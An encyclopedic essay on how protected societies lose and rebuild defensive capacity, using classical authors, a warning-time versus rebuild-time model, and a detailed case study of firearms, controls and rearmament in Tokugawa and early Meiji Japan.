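# Recovering lost defensive capacity after an external protector fails

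## What a protector provides and how a protected society loses capacity

Societies have often relied on an ally, an empire, a foreign garrison or a separate warrior class for some or all of their defence. While the arrangement lasts, it saves the protected society money and spares most of its people from military service. But people who stop practising their own defence lose the ability to defend themselves, and when protection fails they have to recover it quickly, sometimes with an enemy already on the way. Military historians have long asked how fast this ability fades, how fast it returns and what those speeds depend on. These questions became pressing again in 2025 and 2026, as the United States reduced its role in defending Europe and governments began to rely on artificial intelligence for some defensive work.

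A protector is an outside party or system that supplies defence a society would otherwise have to supply itself. The relationship often rests on a security guarantee, a promise (usually in a treaty) to help defend another state if someone attacks it. The promise alone may deter an attacker, but most protectors also station troops, sell weapons and train officers. They also supply what planners call enablers, the supporting functions that make forces effective together, such as intelligence, command, air refuelling and missile warning. Dependence on enablers is easy to overlook because a country can own hundreds of good aircraft and still need its ally to find the targets and refuel the aircraft on the way.

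### The five parts of defensive capacity

Defensive capacity is a society's ability to protect itself. It has five parts: equipment, trained people, command, industry, and the laws and political will to use them. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Strategic Review Glossary of Terms* (2022) lists nine "fundamental inputs to capability": organisation, command and management, personnel, training as units, major weapons and other systems, bases and training grounds, supplies, support services, and industry. All nine fit under equipment, people, command or industry, and none concerns law or political will.

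*Society as a Fundamental Input to Defence Capability* (Hood, 2024) attributes the gap to a bias towards whatever the armed forces control directly. Even industry joined the Australian list only because the government ordered it in 2016. Yet society provides all of the force's money and people, Hood points out, and a military that lacks public consent cannot operate effectively, if at all. Hood would add "society" to the list, which is broader than law and political will, but the argument applies especially to a protected country. Such a country may have ships and crews and still be unable to use them, because its constitution forbids the mission or because no cabinet in living memory has given the order.

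The parts of defensive capacity decline at different speeds. Equipment can last for decades if maintained, though it becomes less useful as rivals modernise. Outsiders can count equipment more easily than they can judge skill, so a protected country may look stronger than it is. Trained people remain available for about the length of a career. A recruit can learn basic military skills in a year or two but loses them without practice, at rates that psychologists have measured. A senior sergeant or staff officer takes many years to develop, and extra money shortens that only a little. Command depends on a fairly small group who have run large operations together. Once an ally's headquarters does that work, the experience is lost as the group retires.

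A protected society can lose its defence industry within a few budget cycles, as orders stop and shipyards lay off their welders. Rebuilding it is slow because much of what the welders knew was tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and never fully write down. Law and political will change at less predictable speeds. A parliament can repeal a ban quickly, but a habit of leaving defence to others may persist after everyone who chose it has died.

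An army can gain experience every year and still become less able to defend its own country if its operations require different capabilities. Australian forces spent the years from 2001 to the mid-2010s on operations in the Middle East, while official doctrine remained the defence of Australia. According to the Australian Government's *Defence Strategic Review* (2023), this had "a major adverse impact" on developing the capabilities that the doctrine required. Any estimate of lost capacity therefore has to specify which task the capacity is for.

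### Three old accounts of the loss

Concern about protected societies losing military capacity goes back some 2,400 years. After the Persian invasions of Greece, Athens led a league of cities that contributed ships or money to a common war effort. According to Thucydides, in *History of the Peloponnesian War* (Crawley's translation, 1914), most of the allies came to prefer paying because they wanted to avoid service away from home. Athens enlarged its navy with their money, and "a revolt always found them without resources or experience for war". Another English translation has "without preparation and without experience", which puts less weight on funds and more on readiness. In either wording, the ally's crews lose their practice, and the protector gains ships that it can later use against the ally.

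It is hard to establish how many cities made the swap. Blackman, in *The Athenian Navy and Allied Naval Contributions in the Pentecontaetia*, calls the evidence scrappy and names only Lesbos, Chios and Samos as certain suppliers of ships at the start, with Thasos very probable, although Thucydides' argument implies a larger number. Samos offers a partial check on the theory because it still had a fleet when it revolted in 440 BC. It fought Athens at sea and held out into the ninth month before surrendering. Its ships gave it time and the means to fight, but other cities' contributions had already made Athens too strong for it to defeat.

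In *The Muqaddimah* (1377), the North African historian Ibn Khaldun described the loss of defensive capacity as a change in character. City dwellers entrust their lives and property to a ruler and a militia, feel safe behind their walls and stop carrying weapons. After generations of this, dependence becomes "a quality of character that replaces natural disposition". The Bedouin have no walls or militia, so they stay armed and sleep lightly. Townspeople who travel with them in the desert depend on them even for directions and watering places.

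Besides comfort, Ibn Khaldun blames laws enforced by punishment. Punishing people who cannot defend themselves humiliates them, he argues, and this destroys their power to resist. He anticipates the objection that Muhammad's companions obeyed religious law and lost none of their courage, and answers that they restrained themselves out of belief, whereas a government imposes its laws from outside. His contrast between hardy nomads and soft townspeople is too neat, since plenty of walled cities have raised good armies. Still, he describes a slower loss than Thucydides, whose cities lacked ships and practice. It is so gradual that people come to think of their weakness as part of their nature.

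Machiavelli's *The Prince*, written around 1513, discusses auxiliaries, troops that another ruler sends to help and continues to command. Its most useful example of lost capacity, however, is France, which hired foreign soldiers instead. After driving out the English, King Charles VII created a national force of cavalry and infantry. His son Louis XI abolished the infantry and hired Swiss foot soldiers. France kept its cavalry, but the cavalry grew so used to fighting beside the Swiss that, in Machiavelli's judgement, it could no longer win without them.

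An earlier chapter of *The Prince* suggests why rulers notice their state's weakness too late. When a state relies on hired or borrowed troops, "destruction is deferred only so long as the attack is", so the weakness doesn't show in peacetime. Machiavelli recommended an army of the state's own subjects, but the militia he organised for Florence from 1506 broke before Spanish troops at Prato in 1512. Six years had been enough to enrol and arm the men, but not to make them a match for veterans.

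### Four ways protection fails

A protector can lose in battle. Pope Julius II called in Spanish troops for his campaign against Ferrara, and the French routed them at Ravenna in 1512. According to Machiavelli, only an unexpected Swiss rising against the French saved Julius. Such a defeat leaves the protected society very little time to rebuild its own defences, because the enemy has already mobilised and has just beaten the stronger partner.

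A protector can also choose not to help. Theorists have written extensively about abandonment, a protector's failure to give promised help when it is needed. Abandonment complicates planning to rebuild because it can happen without any visible change beforehand. The treaty, the bases and even the foreign troops may all still be in place when the protector decides not to help.

Sometimes the protector keeps helping but asks for money, troops, political concessions or a say in how its client uses its weapons. According to Thucydides, allies revolted against Athens chiefly because they had fallen behind on tribute and ships or failed to serve, and Athens was "very severe and exacting" in collecting what they owed. Such conditions usually leave the client more time to recover than a defeat does, but they also expose its weakness, because a client that cannot defend itself is in no position to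 refuse them.

The protector may even turn on the people it guards. In *Of the dangers incurred by princes or republics*, from his *Discourses on Livy*, Machiavelli describes two Roman legions that stayed behind to protect Capua from the Samnites. With nothing to do, the soldiers planned to seize the city, whose citizens they thought unworthy of advantages "which they knew not how to defend". Rome learned of the plan and stopped it. Another Roman legion seized Rhegium, the city it had come to protect, and killed its people. Machiavelli considers auxiliaries dangerous because they answer to the ruler who sends and pays them, and their hosts have no power over them, though at Capua Rome had also briefly lost control of its legions. He also claims that such help has betrayed hundreds of states for each one it served well, but this is rhetoric, and he gives no count.

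These failures call for different preparations. A state whose ally doesn't send help needs forces that can fight the original enemy. If the ally turns hostile, the state faces an army that knows its roads, occupies its forts and perhaps supplies its ammunition, so even well-trained troops may be of little use.

### Warning time and rebuild time

Warning time is the time between the first clear sign that protection is failing and the moment the society needs its own defence. Rebuild time is the time needed to restore a stated defensive task to a stated standard. A society is exposed when its rebuild time is longer than its warning time.

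*The Challenge of Warning Time in the Contemporary Strategic Environment* (Dibb and Brabin-Smith, 2021), written by two former senior defence officials, describes how Australian governments assumed for decades that they would have at least ten years' warning of a major attack. This let the country keep a "core force" and an "expansion base", and enlarge its forces if intelligence showed that conditions were getting worse. Governments could assume this because no country in the region had the ships, aircraft and transportable troops for an invasion, and none could acquire them in secret or quickly learn to use them. As late as 2016, an official white paper implied that no major attack was likely for twenty years. The government dropped the ten-year assumption in 2020. The 2024 strategy upheld that decision, according to the Perth USAsia Centre's *The 2026 National Defence Strategy*. Its successor,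 the Australian Department of Defence's *2026 National Defence Strategy* (2026), seeks greater self-reliance "over the longer term", with investment of around $425 billion over a decade.

The 2023 Australian review measures warning time as the time an adversary would need to launch a major attack once its intent is clear. A protected society must also watch its protector's intent, which leaves fewer visible signs than an adversary's military preparations. An election can change an ally's policy overnight, much faster than an adversary can build an invasion fleet, which takes years. Dibb and Brabin-Smith write that motive and intent in general can change relatively quickly, and they urge Australia to assess the United States regularly and in detail, which earlier governments had considered improper.

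Warning can be political (rising tension between states), strategic (an enemy building up forces) or tactical (the first movements of an attack). Early signs are the most useful for rebuilding but also the easiest to dismiss. Tactical warning leaves enough time to alert an existing force but far too little to create one.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a coastal state has relied on an ally's navy and must now be able to intercept hostile ships in its own waters. It has five years' warning. It must first pass a new law, and then the rest of the work can be done in parallel.

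| Part | Years, nothing kept | Years, cadre kept |
|---|---|---|
| Law and funding (comes first) | 1 | 1 |
| Ships | 3 | 3 |
| Crews | 2 | 2 |
| Experienced commanders | 6 | 2 |
| Repair yard | 3 | 3 |
| **Rebuild time** | 1 + 6 = **7** | 1 + 3 = **4** |

With nothing kept, the wait for commanders determines how long rebuilding takes, so the state is exposed for two years, and buying the ships a year sooner would not help. If the state has kept a cadre, a small body of trained people around whom a larger force can grow, and this cuts the wait for commanders to two years, rebuilding finishes with a year to spare. But if the cabinet takes eighteen months to believe the warning, rebuilding finishes after five and a half years, half a year too late. As Dibb and Brabin-Smith write, "without timely political response, warning by itself is useless". More generally, a society is exposed whenever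 D + R is greater than W, where D is the delay before the government acts, R is the rebuild time and W is the warning time.

The estimate is probably optimistic. Crews need ships to train on, so some of the work can't start until other work is finished, and an enemy who sees the rebuilding may attack before it is complete. But permanent readiness is expensive, and Dibb and Brabin-Smith concede that keeping large forces on high alert indefinitely would be hard to justify in peacetime. Relying on warning is a reasonable risk for many countries, provided that someone keeps reassessing it.

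### Restriction, disarmament and reliance

Historical cases of lost defensive capacity cover three situations, each of which leaves a society with different things to rebuild from. In one, a society limits its own arms, as Costa Rica did when it abolished its army in 1948. Its government can reverse that decision, and can meanwhile keep whatever police, workshops or training it likes. Such a society may have no protector in the ordinary sense, if distance or peaceful neighbours keep it safe.

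Disarmament by a victor is more abrupt, as in Germany after the First World War and Japan after the Second. The Allies eliminated weapons and arms factories and forbade new ones, but thousands of experienced officers and engineers were still alive. The chance of a fast recovery after such a disarmament is therefore highest at first and declines as these people age.

A country that relies on an ally can have equipment and people that appear to be in good order, yet lose command capacity, enablers and the parts of its industry that the ally's products have replaced. Machiavelli's example of the French cavalry shows how a force can look complete and still be unable to fight alone.

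Ibn Khaldun's distinction between inner and outer restraint suggests that an imposed ban on having an army should damage a people's will to defend itself more than a chosen one. The opposite is just as plausible, because a humiliated nation may want its army back, while one that chose to live without an army may have grown proud of the choice. American occupiers disarmed postwar Japan, its own governments kept many of the limits, and an alliance with the United States made up for the forces it lacked. When such a country takes decades to rearm, the delay alone does not prove that it had lost the ability, because it may have lacked permission or seen no need for much of that time.

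## Firearms and military skill in Tokugawa Japan, 1603–1853

Distance from the European powers, peace at home and strict limits on foreign contact kept Tokugawa Japan safe for about two hundred years without an external protector. The period began in 1603, after more than a century of civil war, when Tokugawa Ieyasu became shogun, the military ruler to whom some 260 regional lords owed obedience. He defeated his last rivals at Osaka in 1615. One serious revolt followed, on the Shimabara peninsula in 1637, which Keith, in *Taking up the Gun*, calls the only large-scale challenge to the shogunate since its consolidation. After that, nobody fought a war on Japan's main islands until the 1860s. Japan therefore shows how a long period of safety affects a country's weapons and skills when no ally's choices are involved.

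### Perrin's claim and its critics

The best-known account is *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Portuguese travellers brought matchlocks, guns fired by a smouldering cord, to Japan in 1543, and local smiths were soon making excellent copies. In an early review, *A Giant Step Back*, Watt (1979) summarises Perrin's view of what followed. By the late sixteenth century the Japanese probably had more and better guns than any European nation and shot more skilfully, though they lagged in artillery. But the samurai, the hereditary warrior class, had spent their careers mastering the sword and objected to facing peasants who had learned to shoot in very little time. The government made gunmaking a monopoly and permitted only a tiny output, and people gradually stopped using guns until American warships arrived in 1853.

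Perrin took this as proof that people can choose to give up a technology. Watt enjoyed the book but doubted the proof, because the events took place in a closed feudal country during a long peace. That objection would hold even if Perrin had every fact right.

Historians of Japan say that Perrin's central claim is wrong. Peter Lorge, quoted in lupusyonderboy's *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, writes that "Perrin's view was simply wrong; the Japanese did not give up guns". Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, collects Japanese research from the 1980s onwards and concludes that every class went on owning guns. In the main districts of the Kumamoto domain (a lord's territory), villagers had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the villages of Shiiba mountain, 955 households owned 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns had risen to 586 by 1836. Howell (2009), in *The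 Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, found that guns were also surprisingly common in villages around Edo (now Tokyo), the shogun's capital, but that for much of the period people thought of them as farm tools for frightening or killing animals that ate their crops.

### How the controls worked

Controls on villagers' weapons began before the Tokugawa. In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who was close to unifying the country, ordered villagers to surrender their swords, short swords, bows, spears and guns. The order's second article mentioned only swords and short swords, Enomoto points out, and the main purpose was to stop villagers from wearing them, so that anyone could tell a warrior from a farmer. Officials therefore did less than people have long imagined, which Murakami (村上), in *猟師鉄砲の地域格差*, a study of hunters' guns, describes as confiscating firearms once peace made them unnecessary.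 A list of confiscated weapons from Kaga has 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords, 160 spears and no guns. In three areas near Hideyoshi's castle, villagers seem to have lost the right to fire guns but could still own them.

From 1607 the Tokugawa barred the smiths of Kunitomo, a gunmaking village in what is now the city of Nagahama, from travelling to other provinces, sharing their methods or selling a gun without first reporting to Edo. A magistrate later supervised them, and the shogunate paid them a stipend even when they made no guns, to give them less reason to seek other buyers. Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, describes Kunitomo as the only authorised gunmaking centre. If so, the restriction did not stop production elsewhere. Smiths in the port of Sakai, near Osaka, were taking orders for thousands of guns in the 1650s, and Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport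 and Tourism (MLIT), in a guide to historic gunmaking, reports that the Sendai domain secretly set up its own gun works.

Officials still supervised Sakai's gunsmiths closely. Under a pledge of 1696, smiths had to tell the city magistrate at once about any order for a gun firing balls of about 38 grams or more, and report orders for smaller guns every month. According to *堺の刃物鍛冶と鉄炮鍛冶*, a study of the city's blade and gun makers by Yabuta (藪田, 2023), the shogun's governor at Osaka Castle heard in 1743 that two Sakai smiths had an order for 800 new guns. Officials summoned both men and found that a lord wanted 250 old guns repaired.

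The shogunate introduced licensing for village guns in stages. In 1657 it restricted guns in the Kantō, the plain around Edo, to hunting in the mountains and protecting crops. In 1661 it told lords and magistrates there to license hunters and confiscate any other guns they found. The rules spread to the whole country under the shogun Tsunayoshi. From 1685 nobody could use a gun without the local lord's permission, and in 1687 a new commissioner of firearms began to search the Kantō for unregistered guns. A farmer's gun nominally belonged to the lord. The farmer borrowed it for a season or a year and carried a wooden tag as a licence.

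Villages handled most of the daily control of guns. Enomoto describes a man who asked to keep his gun for another year. His village judged him selfish, refused, and gave the gun to someone it trusted.

The registers from these years provide the best evidence against Perrin. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the lord's warriors only 200. Galindo García gives a breakdown that seems to come from the same survey: 439 guns for scaring animals, 87 for hunting, 14 for self-defence and 500 that officials confiscated, or 1,040 in total. Enomoto doesn't mention that officials confiscated nearly half of the guns they found. The 540 that remained were still well over twice the warriors' stock.

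The usual estimate, based on the size of the samurai population, is that 150,000 to 200,000 guns were in circulation across the country. Howell warns that the true number may have been far higher. Most of the guns were old weapons from the civil wars.

Despite the number of guns, people rarely shot at each other. Enomoto describes an informal agreement between lords and villagers. Protesting villagers fired guns as signals but did not aim them at their lord's men, and lords held their fire in return, partly because a lord who shot his own farmers risked losing his legitimacy. The main exception was the Shimabara revolt. Afterward, the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his territory, and his successor returned them in 1639.

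### Production and repair

Perrin's claims about production are better supported. According to Galindo García, Sakai made 3,883 guns in 1653 and 2,483 in 1657. Galindo García then gives two incompatible figures for the Genroku era (1688 to 1704), with output falling to "about five hundred" a year in one passage and "less than fifty" in another shortly after. Both passages cite the same book by the historian Udagawa Takehisa.

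Yabuta's work draws on a Sakai city record of the guns that provincial customers ordered each year from 1652 to 1694. The record counts orders, so actual output may have differed. In the Genroku years it covers, annual orders fell below 500. The city then had between 70 and 100 gunsmiths, so 500 orders would have meant five to seven guns each, which Yabuta considers a deplorable slump. The lower figure of 50 would have meant less than one gun per gunsmith, so it looks like a slip, probably a lost zero.

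The figures for Kunitomo have a similar but more serious problem. Galindo García reports that its smiths made 53 large and 334 small matchlocks between 1625 and 1673, and even fewer in the early eighteenth century, and calls the total negligible for a warrior class of about a million. In lupusyonderboy's summary of Perrin, however, these figures are standing government orders for 53 large guns and 334 small ones in alternate years. Ten years of such orders would total more than 1,900 guns, about five times Galindo García's figure for roughly half a century. The government was buying few guns in either case, but the lower total is not reliable evidence that gunmaking had all but stopped.

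Later gunsmithing at Sakai looks more like maintenance than abandonment of firearms. Yabuta found order records for sixteen years between 1708 and 1742, and new guns appear in only four of those years. The rest of the work was repair. One small domain, Takatori, sent in 349 guns for repair over four separate years. Lords were paying to keep their guns usable after a century in castle storehouses.

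Demand for guns recovered well before any American warship appeared. The Inoue family of Sakai, whose account books survive, took orders for about 30 new guns in 1752 and for more than 200 a year by the early 1840s. In 1842 the city's nineteen gunsmithing houses together supplied 239 lords. Yabuta attributes the revival to a government campaign for martial training in the late eighteenth century and to worry about Russian expansion from the north. Sakai could respond because the repair trade had kept its workshops open and its smiths in practice.

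But the new guns were still matchlocks. MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan* notes that the matchlock remained dominant for three centuries. The Japanese had known of flintlocks, which strike their own spark, since 1643, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun Yoshimune in 1721, but they remained curiosities. Flintlocks are better mainly in battle, because men can stand closer together without burning cords near each other's powder and can fire sooner after an alarm. Target shooters and farmers waiting for boar had little reason to switch.

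### Skills that faded and skills that lasted

Gunsmiths kept their methods secret, which made the craft easy to lose. *3次元CGによる火縄銃製作の可視化* (Hayashi 林, 2024) uses computer graphics to reconstruct how an Inoue gun was made, relying partly on a manual by the Kunitomo smith Ikkansai, dated 1818 in one place and 1828 in another. A former chief minister of the shogunate had asked Ikkansai to publish what had been family secrets, and Ikkansai hoped to standardise methods that varied between workshops. The manual gives materials and exact dimensions but omits the screw that closes the rear of the barrel. Hayashi doubts that anyone could make a gun from the manual alone, because so much depended on experience that smiths could not write down. No matchlock makers remain in Japan, and researchers still aren't sure how the smiths wound a long strip of hot iron around the barrel.

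That final loss came after 1868, when Western rifles ended the trade. In 1853 Japan still had working gunsmiths, as well as blade and tool makers with overlapping skills. These craftsmen could still forge and finish metal, but Hayashi reports no major innovation in gunmaking after wartime demand fell away.

Soldiers' knowledge disappeared sooner. In a handbook for foot soldiers written between 1657 and 1683, thirty soldiers and porters pass on advice. They recommend a range of about 100 metres, tell gunners facing cavalry to shoot the horse before the rider, and explain how to keep warm by rubbing crushed pepper on the legs and how to make soup from rope. MLIT's *《杂兵物语》*, a short guide to the handbook, explains that men with battle experience were becoming scarce by then, so warriors needed new ways to pass on what they knew. The advice is good, but reading it could not give a recruit the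 experience of standing in a line of gunners against a cavalry charge.

Training in shooting thrived under the Tokugawa. Between 1608 and 1621, eight schools of gunnery produced seventy-two scrolls of instruction, and by the end of the period there were more than two hundred schools. Many samurai studied shooting as a martial art alongside archery and swordsmanship, contrary to Perrin's account of them as despising the gun. But they trained for individual accuracy. Udagawa's research, as Yabuta reports it, suggests that shooting became a matter of tactics again only in the later part of the period, when the lords began to worry about foreign ships.

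Commanding large forces was the hardest skill to practise in peacetime. The early shoguns' great hunts served as field exercises. Hidetada, the second shogun, took 20,000 men on one in 1606. The custom lapsed under Tsunayoshi. Yoshimune revived it in 1725 and 1726, but regular hunts on that scale did not follow. Lords also marched to Edo and back with armed escorts in military order, with an advance guard of gunners, but the shogunate limited the size of these escorts. Under the rules of 1721, a middling lord could bring three or four horsemen, twenty foot soldiers and thirty attendants.

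The government's forces had already shown some weakness at Shimabara in 1638, only twenty-three years after the last big siege. The government sent about 120,000 men with cannon against perhaps 37,000 rebels, many of them women and children, and still struggled to defeat them. Enomoto suggests that one reason was the rebels' skill with guns, which villagers used every day to hunt pests. By 1700 hardly anyone alive had seen a battle.

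Howell finds that from the 1840s onwards, as order in the countryside began to break down, villagers again came to treat their guns as weapons. Ibn Khaldun would have expected the farmers to lose their nerve as well after generations of leaving their safety to a ruler, and Enomoto agrees that they carried weapons less once their lords dealt with bandits and hostile neighbours. But they had kept their guns and a reason to practise with them, which seems to have mattered more than being protected for two centuries.

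### Noticing the gap, 1808–1853

Foreign ships showed how far Japan had fallen behind. In October 1808 the British frigate HMS *Phaeton* sailed into Nagasaki under a Dutch flag, looking for Dutch merchant ships to capture. Its crew seized two men from the Dutch trading post, and its captain demanded food and water and threatened to burn the shipping in the harbour. The Saga domain was responsible for guarding Nagasaki that year. It should have had about a thousand men there, but it had sent most of them home to save money, leaving only a hundred or so. The city's magistrate wanted to attack the frigate but could not. He handed over the supplies and killed himself after the ship left.

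The forts at Nagasaki had too few men that week, and their commanders had never faced a real attack, so better muskets would not have saved the city. Both failings had gone unnoticed while no enemy came.

The shogunate's first major response was an 1825 order for coastal domains to drive off any Western ship on sight. Following this order, shore batteries fired in 1837 on the *Morrison*, an unarmed American merchant ship that had come partly to return shipwrecked Japanese sailors, but did little damage. Some Japanese writers wanted the country to do more. Aizawa Seishisai argued in 1825 that it could resist foreign influence only by adopting foreign weapons.

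News of Britain's war with China, which began in 1839, strengthened that argument. Takashima Shūhan, a Nagasaki official who had learned European gunnery from the Dutch and bought weapons with his own money, petitioned the shogunate to modernise. In June 1841 it let him give a demonstration on a plain outside Edo. About a hundred men fired volleys to commands in Dutch, and his gunners used mortars, a howitzer and light field guns. European armies had practised this sort of drill for two centuries, but almost nobody watching had seen it before. Traditional gunnery instructors belittled the display. The shogunate bought the guns and allowed Takashima to teach his methods to one of its retainers, Egawa Tan'an. In 1842, however, Takashima's enemies had him arrested, and he spent the next decade in custody.

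Also in 1842, the scholar Sakuma Shōzan wrote a critique of Edo's coastal defences. That year the shogunate withdrew the 1825 order because it had seen what British ships had done to China, and told its officials to give foreign ships fuel and water and send them away.

Japan had forty-five years of warning after the *Phaeton*, which should have been enough, but it let most of that time pass without rearming. One cause was money. Tokugawa Nariaki, a senior member of the ruling family, tried to obtain funds for rearmament and failed. The other cause was the shogunate's own arms controls. It had restricted guns and large ships to keep the lords weak, and to defend the coast it would have to let them rearm. Some of those lords, such as the rulers of Satsuma and Chōshū in the south-west, were descendants of Ieyasu's old enemies. The shogunate may have seen a well-armed Satsuma as a more immediate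 danger than the British navy, and events in the 1860s proved that fear correct.

By 1853 the gap between Japanese and Western forces was widest at sea. Japan had no ocean-going warships, while Western navies had steamships and guns that fired explosive shells. On land, European infantry had largely replaced the flintlock with muskets fired by a small copper cap, which worked in almost any weather, and some armies were beginning to issue rifles accurate at several hundred metres. Most Japanese gunners still had matchlocks, though a few domains had begun to copy Dutch weapons in small numbers.

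In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry brought four American warships, two of them steamers, to the mouth of Edo Bay and demanded that Japan open its ports. He said he would return for an answer in the spring. By the end of the year, the shogunate had lifted its ban on building large ships and released Takashima.

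## How Japan rebuilt its armed forces, 1853–1905

Japan defeated Russia on land and at sea in 1905, fifty-two years after Perry's arrival. Some parts of its defensive capacity had taken much longer to rebuild than others. By about 1865, Japanese lords were buying modern rifles by the thousand, but the first large armoured warship built in a Japanese yard did not enter service until 1907.

### Cannon, muskets and a naval school

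Saga, the domain that had left Nagasaki undermanned in 1808, began rearming before Perry came. The *Phaeton* and Britain's defeat of China had alarmed the domain, according to Saga Museum's *Guarding Nagasaki Harbor and the Sign of Saga Domain's Modernization*. In 1850 Saga built Japan's first reverberatory furnace, which burns fuel in a separate chamber and passes the hot gases over the metal, so founders can melt enough clean iron for a large gun. The builders worked from Dutch technical books and included swordsmiths and metal casters chosen for their skill regardless of rank. They completed their first cannon only after many failures, according to the museum's *Picture of the Tsuiji reverberatory furnace*. When the shogunate wanted guns for new batteries in Edo Bay in 1853, Saga built a second furnace and agreed to make fifty, according to the museum's *Arrival of the Black Ships and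 the Modernization of Saga Domain*.

Surviving craft skills helped here. Other domains built furnaces too. In 1857 the engineer Ōshima Takatō, also working from a Dutch book, built a small blast furnace at Kamaishi to supply those furnaces with iron. The Institute of Developing Economies, in *Iron and Steel*, attributes Ōshima's success to applying European principles in a Japanese setting, not to the Western design itself.

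But skill could not make up for unsuitable iron. Takashima's pupil Egawa Tan'an began another furnace at Nirayama, south-west of Edo. *Nirayama Reverberatory furnace and its Cannon Casting*, a foundry engineering study, concludes that the works cast at least three iron cannon, but cast them poorly because it could not get pig iron with enough silicon. Low-silicon iron tends to set hard and brittle, which is dangerous in a gun. Domains also kept secrets from one another. Chōshū sent four men to Saga in 1855 to learn how to build a furnace, but Saga refused to teach them. According to MLIT, one of them brought home some rough sketches.

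Muskets were easier to make. In 1855 the shogunate planned to make 10,000 on a Dutch pattern, and by 1861 gunnery teachers working under contract had produced 8,000, according to the Tokyo historian Toru Hoya, in *Bakumatsu [Late Tokugawa] Period*. But these were smoothbores, and Western armies were switching to rifles, whose grooved barrels spin the bullet and keep it straight. Rifles had been slow to load until the French officer Claude Minié designed a bullet that slid down the barrel easily and expanded into the grooves on firing. In a test Hoya describes, twenty men fired ten shots each at a large target. At 300 yards they hit it with 16 per cent of their musket shots and 55 per cent of their Minié shots. At 400 yards they hit it with 4.5 and 52.5 per cent. Egawa's works planned to make 2,000 copies of an American rifle in 1861, but Japanese workshops could not make rifles that loaded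 at the breech (the rear of the barrel), or the newest steel cannon.

The shogunate needed foreign teachers for its navy, so in 1855 it opened a school at Nagasaki with about twenty Dutch instructors. A second Dutch detachment arrived in 1857 aboard the *Kanrin Maru*, the first screw-driven steam warship built for Japan. After the detachment left in 1859, the Japanese had to handle the ship themselves, according to the Cultural Heritage Agency of the Netherlands' *The history of the Kanrin Maru shipwreck*. In 1860 they took it across the Pacific. An American naval officer and his sailors did much of the work in the storms on the way out, but the Japanese crew brought the ship home with only a few Americans aboard.

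Five years had produced a crew that could just about cross an ocean, but senior officers took longer to train. Akamatsu Noriyoshi entered the Nagasaki school in 1857, sailed on the *Kanrin Maru*, and studied shipbuilding and science in the Netherlands from 1862 to 1868. According to the National Diet Library's *Students Studying in the Netherlands at the End of the Edo Period*, he became a rear admiral in 1874, seventeen years after he started.

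### Two bombardments and an open market

In August 1863 a British squadron attacked Kagoshima, the capital of the Satsuma domain, after Satsuma men killed a British merchant. The shore batteries killed the captain of the British flagship, and the squadron left without landing troops, but much of the town burned. Chōshū, another domain, had begun firing on foreign ships in the Shimonoseki strait that summer. In September 1864 British, French, Dutch and American warships silenced its batteries within days, and landing parties carried off the guns.

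Ten years after Perry's arrival, neither Satsuma nor Chōshū could defend its coast. But the Western attackers left, and both domains kept their governments, revenue and most of their men. They gave up trying to expel the foreigners and bought weapons from them instead.

The timing was lucky. The American Civil War ended in 1865, leaving a huge surplus of British-made Enfield rifles, many of which reached Japan through Hong Kong and Shanghai. Romanchev (2024), in *Guns for the Samurai*, gives import figures for Nagasaki, Yokohama and Kobe-Osaka. They produce these totals:

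| Year | Small arms imported |
|---|---|
| 1863 | 5,817 |
| 1864 | 11,568 |
| 1865 | 82,693 |
| 1866 | 74,620 |
| 1867 | 167,700 |
| 1868 | 156,835 |
| 1869 | 107,776 |
| **Total** | **607,009** |

The 1866 figure is partly an estimate, because a fire destroyed the Yokohama ledgers. Romanchev also reports a lower total of 516,844. Even that is well over twice the usual estimate of all the old guns in the country. After the civil war of 1868–69, the new government collected 370,402 guns from the domains, four-fifths of them muzzle-loading Minié-type rifles. The missing guns may include pistols counted in the trade statistics and weapons that dealers resold abroad after the war.

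Foreign sellers sometimes supplied poor weapons. In 1855 an American ship brought 10,000 obsolete flintlocks, at five dollars each. But buyers could choose among competing merchants. Satsuma's purchase list, reproduced by Hoya, names about a dozen and shows how much their prices varied. In 1867 Satsuma paid 11 ryō apiece for one lot of long Enfields and 25 for another lot six months later. A ryō was then nominally worth enough rice to feed one person for a year. Satsuma had received about 4,000 rifles by January 1868, some fifteen months after getting permission to buy. *The Global Weapons Trade and the Meiji Restoration* (Hellyer and Fuess, 2020) finds that the same merchants often supplied several sides, and that the trade extended well beyond the few young adventurers usually associated with it.

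### From rifle units to a national army

A rifle took less skill to use than a matchlock. At a contest before the lord of Satsuma in 1865, a master of the old gunnery and his best pupils fired repeatedly at a metal target 200 yards away and mostly missed. An eleven-year-old boy with an American breech-loader put every bullet halfway through the metal. Two centuries of matchlock schools had given Satsuma little advantage with rifles, but the schools' pupils also had less to catch up on than one might think from the drill manuals.

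Fighting as a unit was harder to learn. In 1862 the shogunate turned down an offer of Swiss rifles because its men lacked the training to use them, and Romanchev finds that Japan often had more guns than people to carry them. From 1863 Chōshū dealt with the shortage of men by forming mixed companies of lower samurai and commoners, which began with old muskets. In 1865 Satsuma helped Chōshū obtain 4,300 Minié rifles and about 3,000 older guns.

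The shogunate invaded Chōshū in the summer of 1866 and lost. A samurai from another domain, whose diary Hoya quotes, watched the Chōshū riflemen run forward together, scatter, find cover and show their faces only to fire or crawl. They loaded their guns from the back, relieved tired men with fresh ones and carried "not a single spear". It had taken them three years to learn to fight like this. Satsuma's refusal to join the invasion and the shogun's death during the campaign also helped Chōshū.

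The shogunate had also begun reforming its forces, recruiting soldiers from its own lands from 1862 and receiving a French military mission in 1867. When civil war broke out in January 1868, it owned about 75,000 modern guns, against at most 60,000 for Satsuma, Chōshū and their closest allies. It lost the opening battle at Toba-Fushimi despite having twice as many breech-loaders. Its opponents took power in the name of the emperor Meiji, and the last Tokugawa forces surrendered in 1869.

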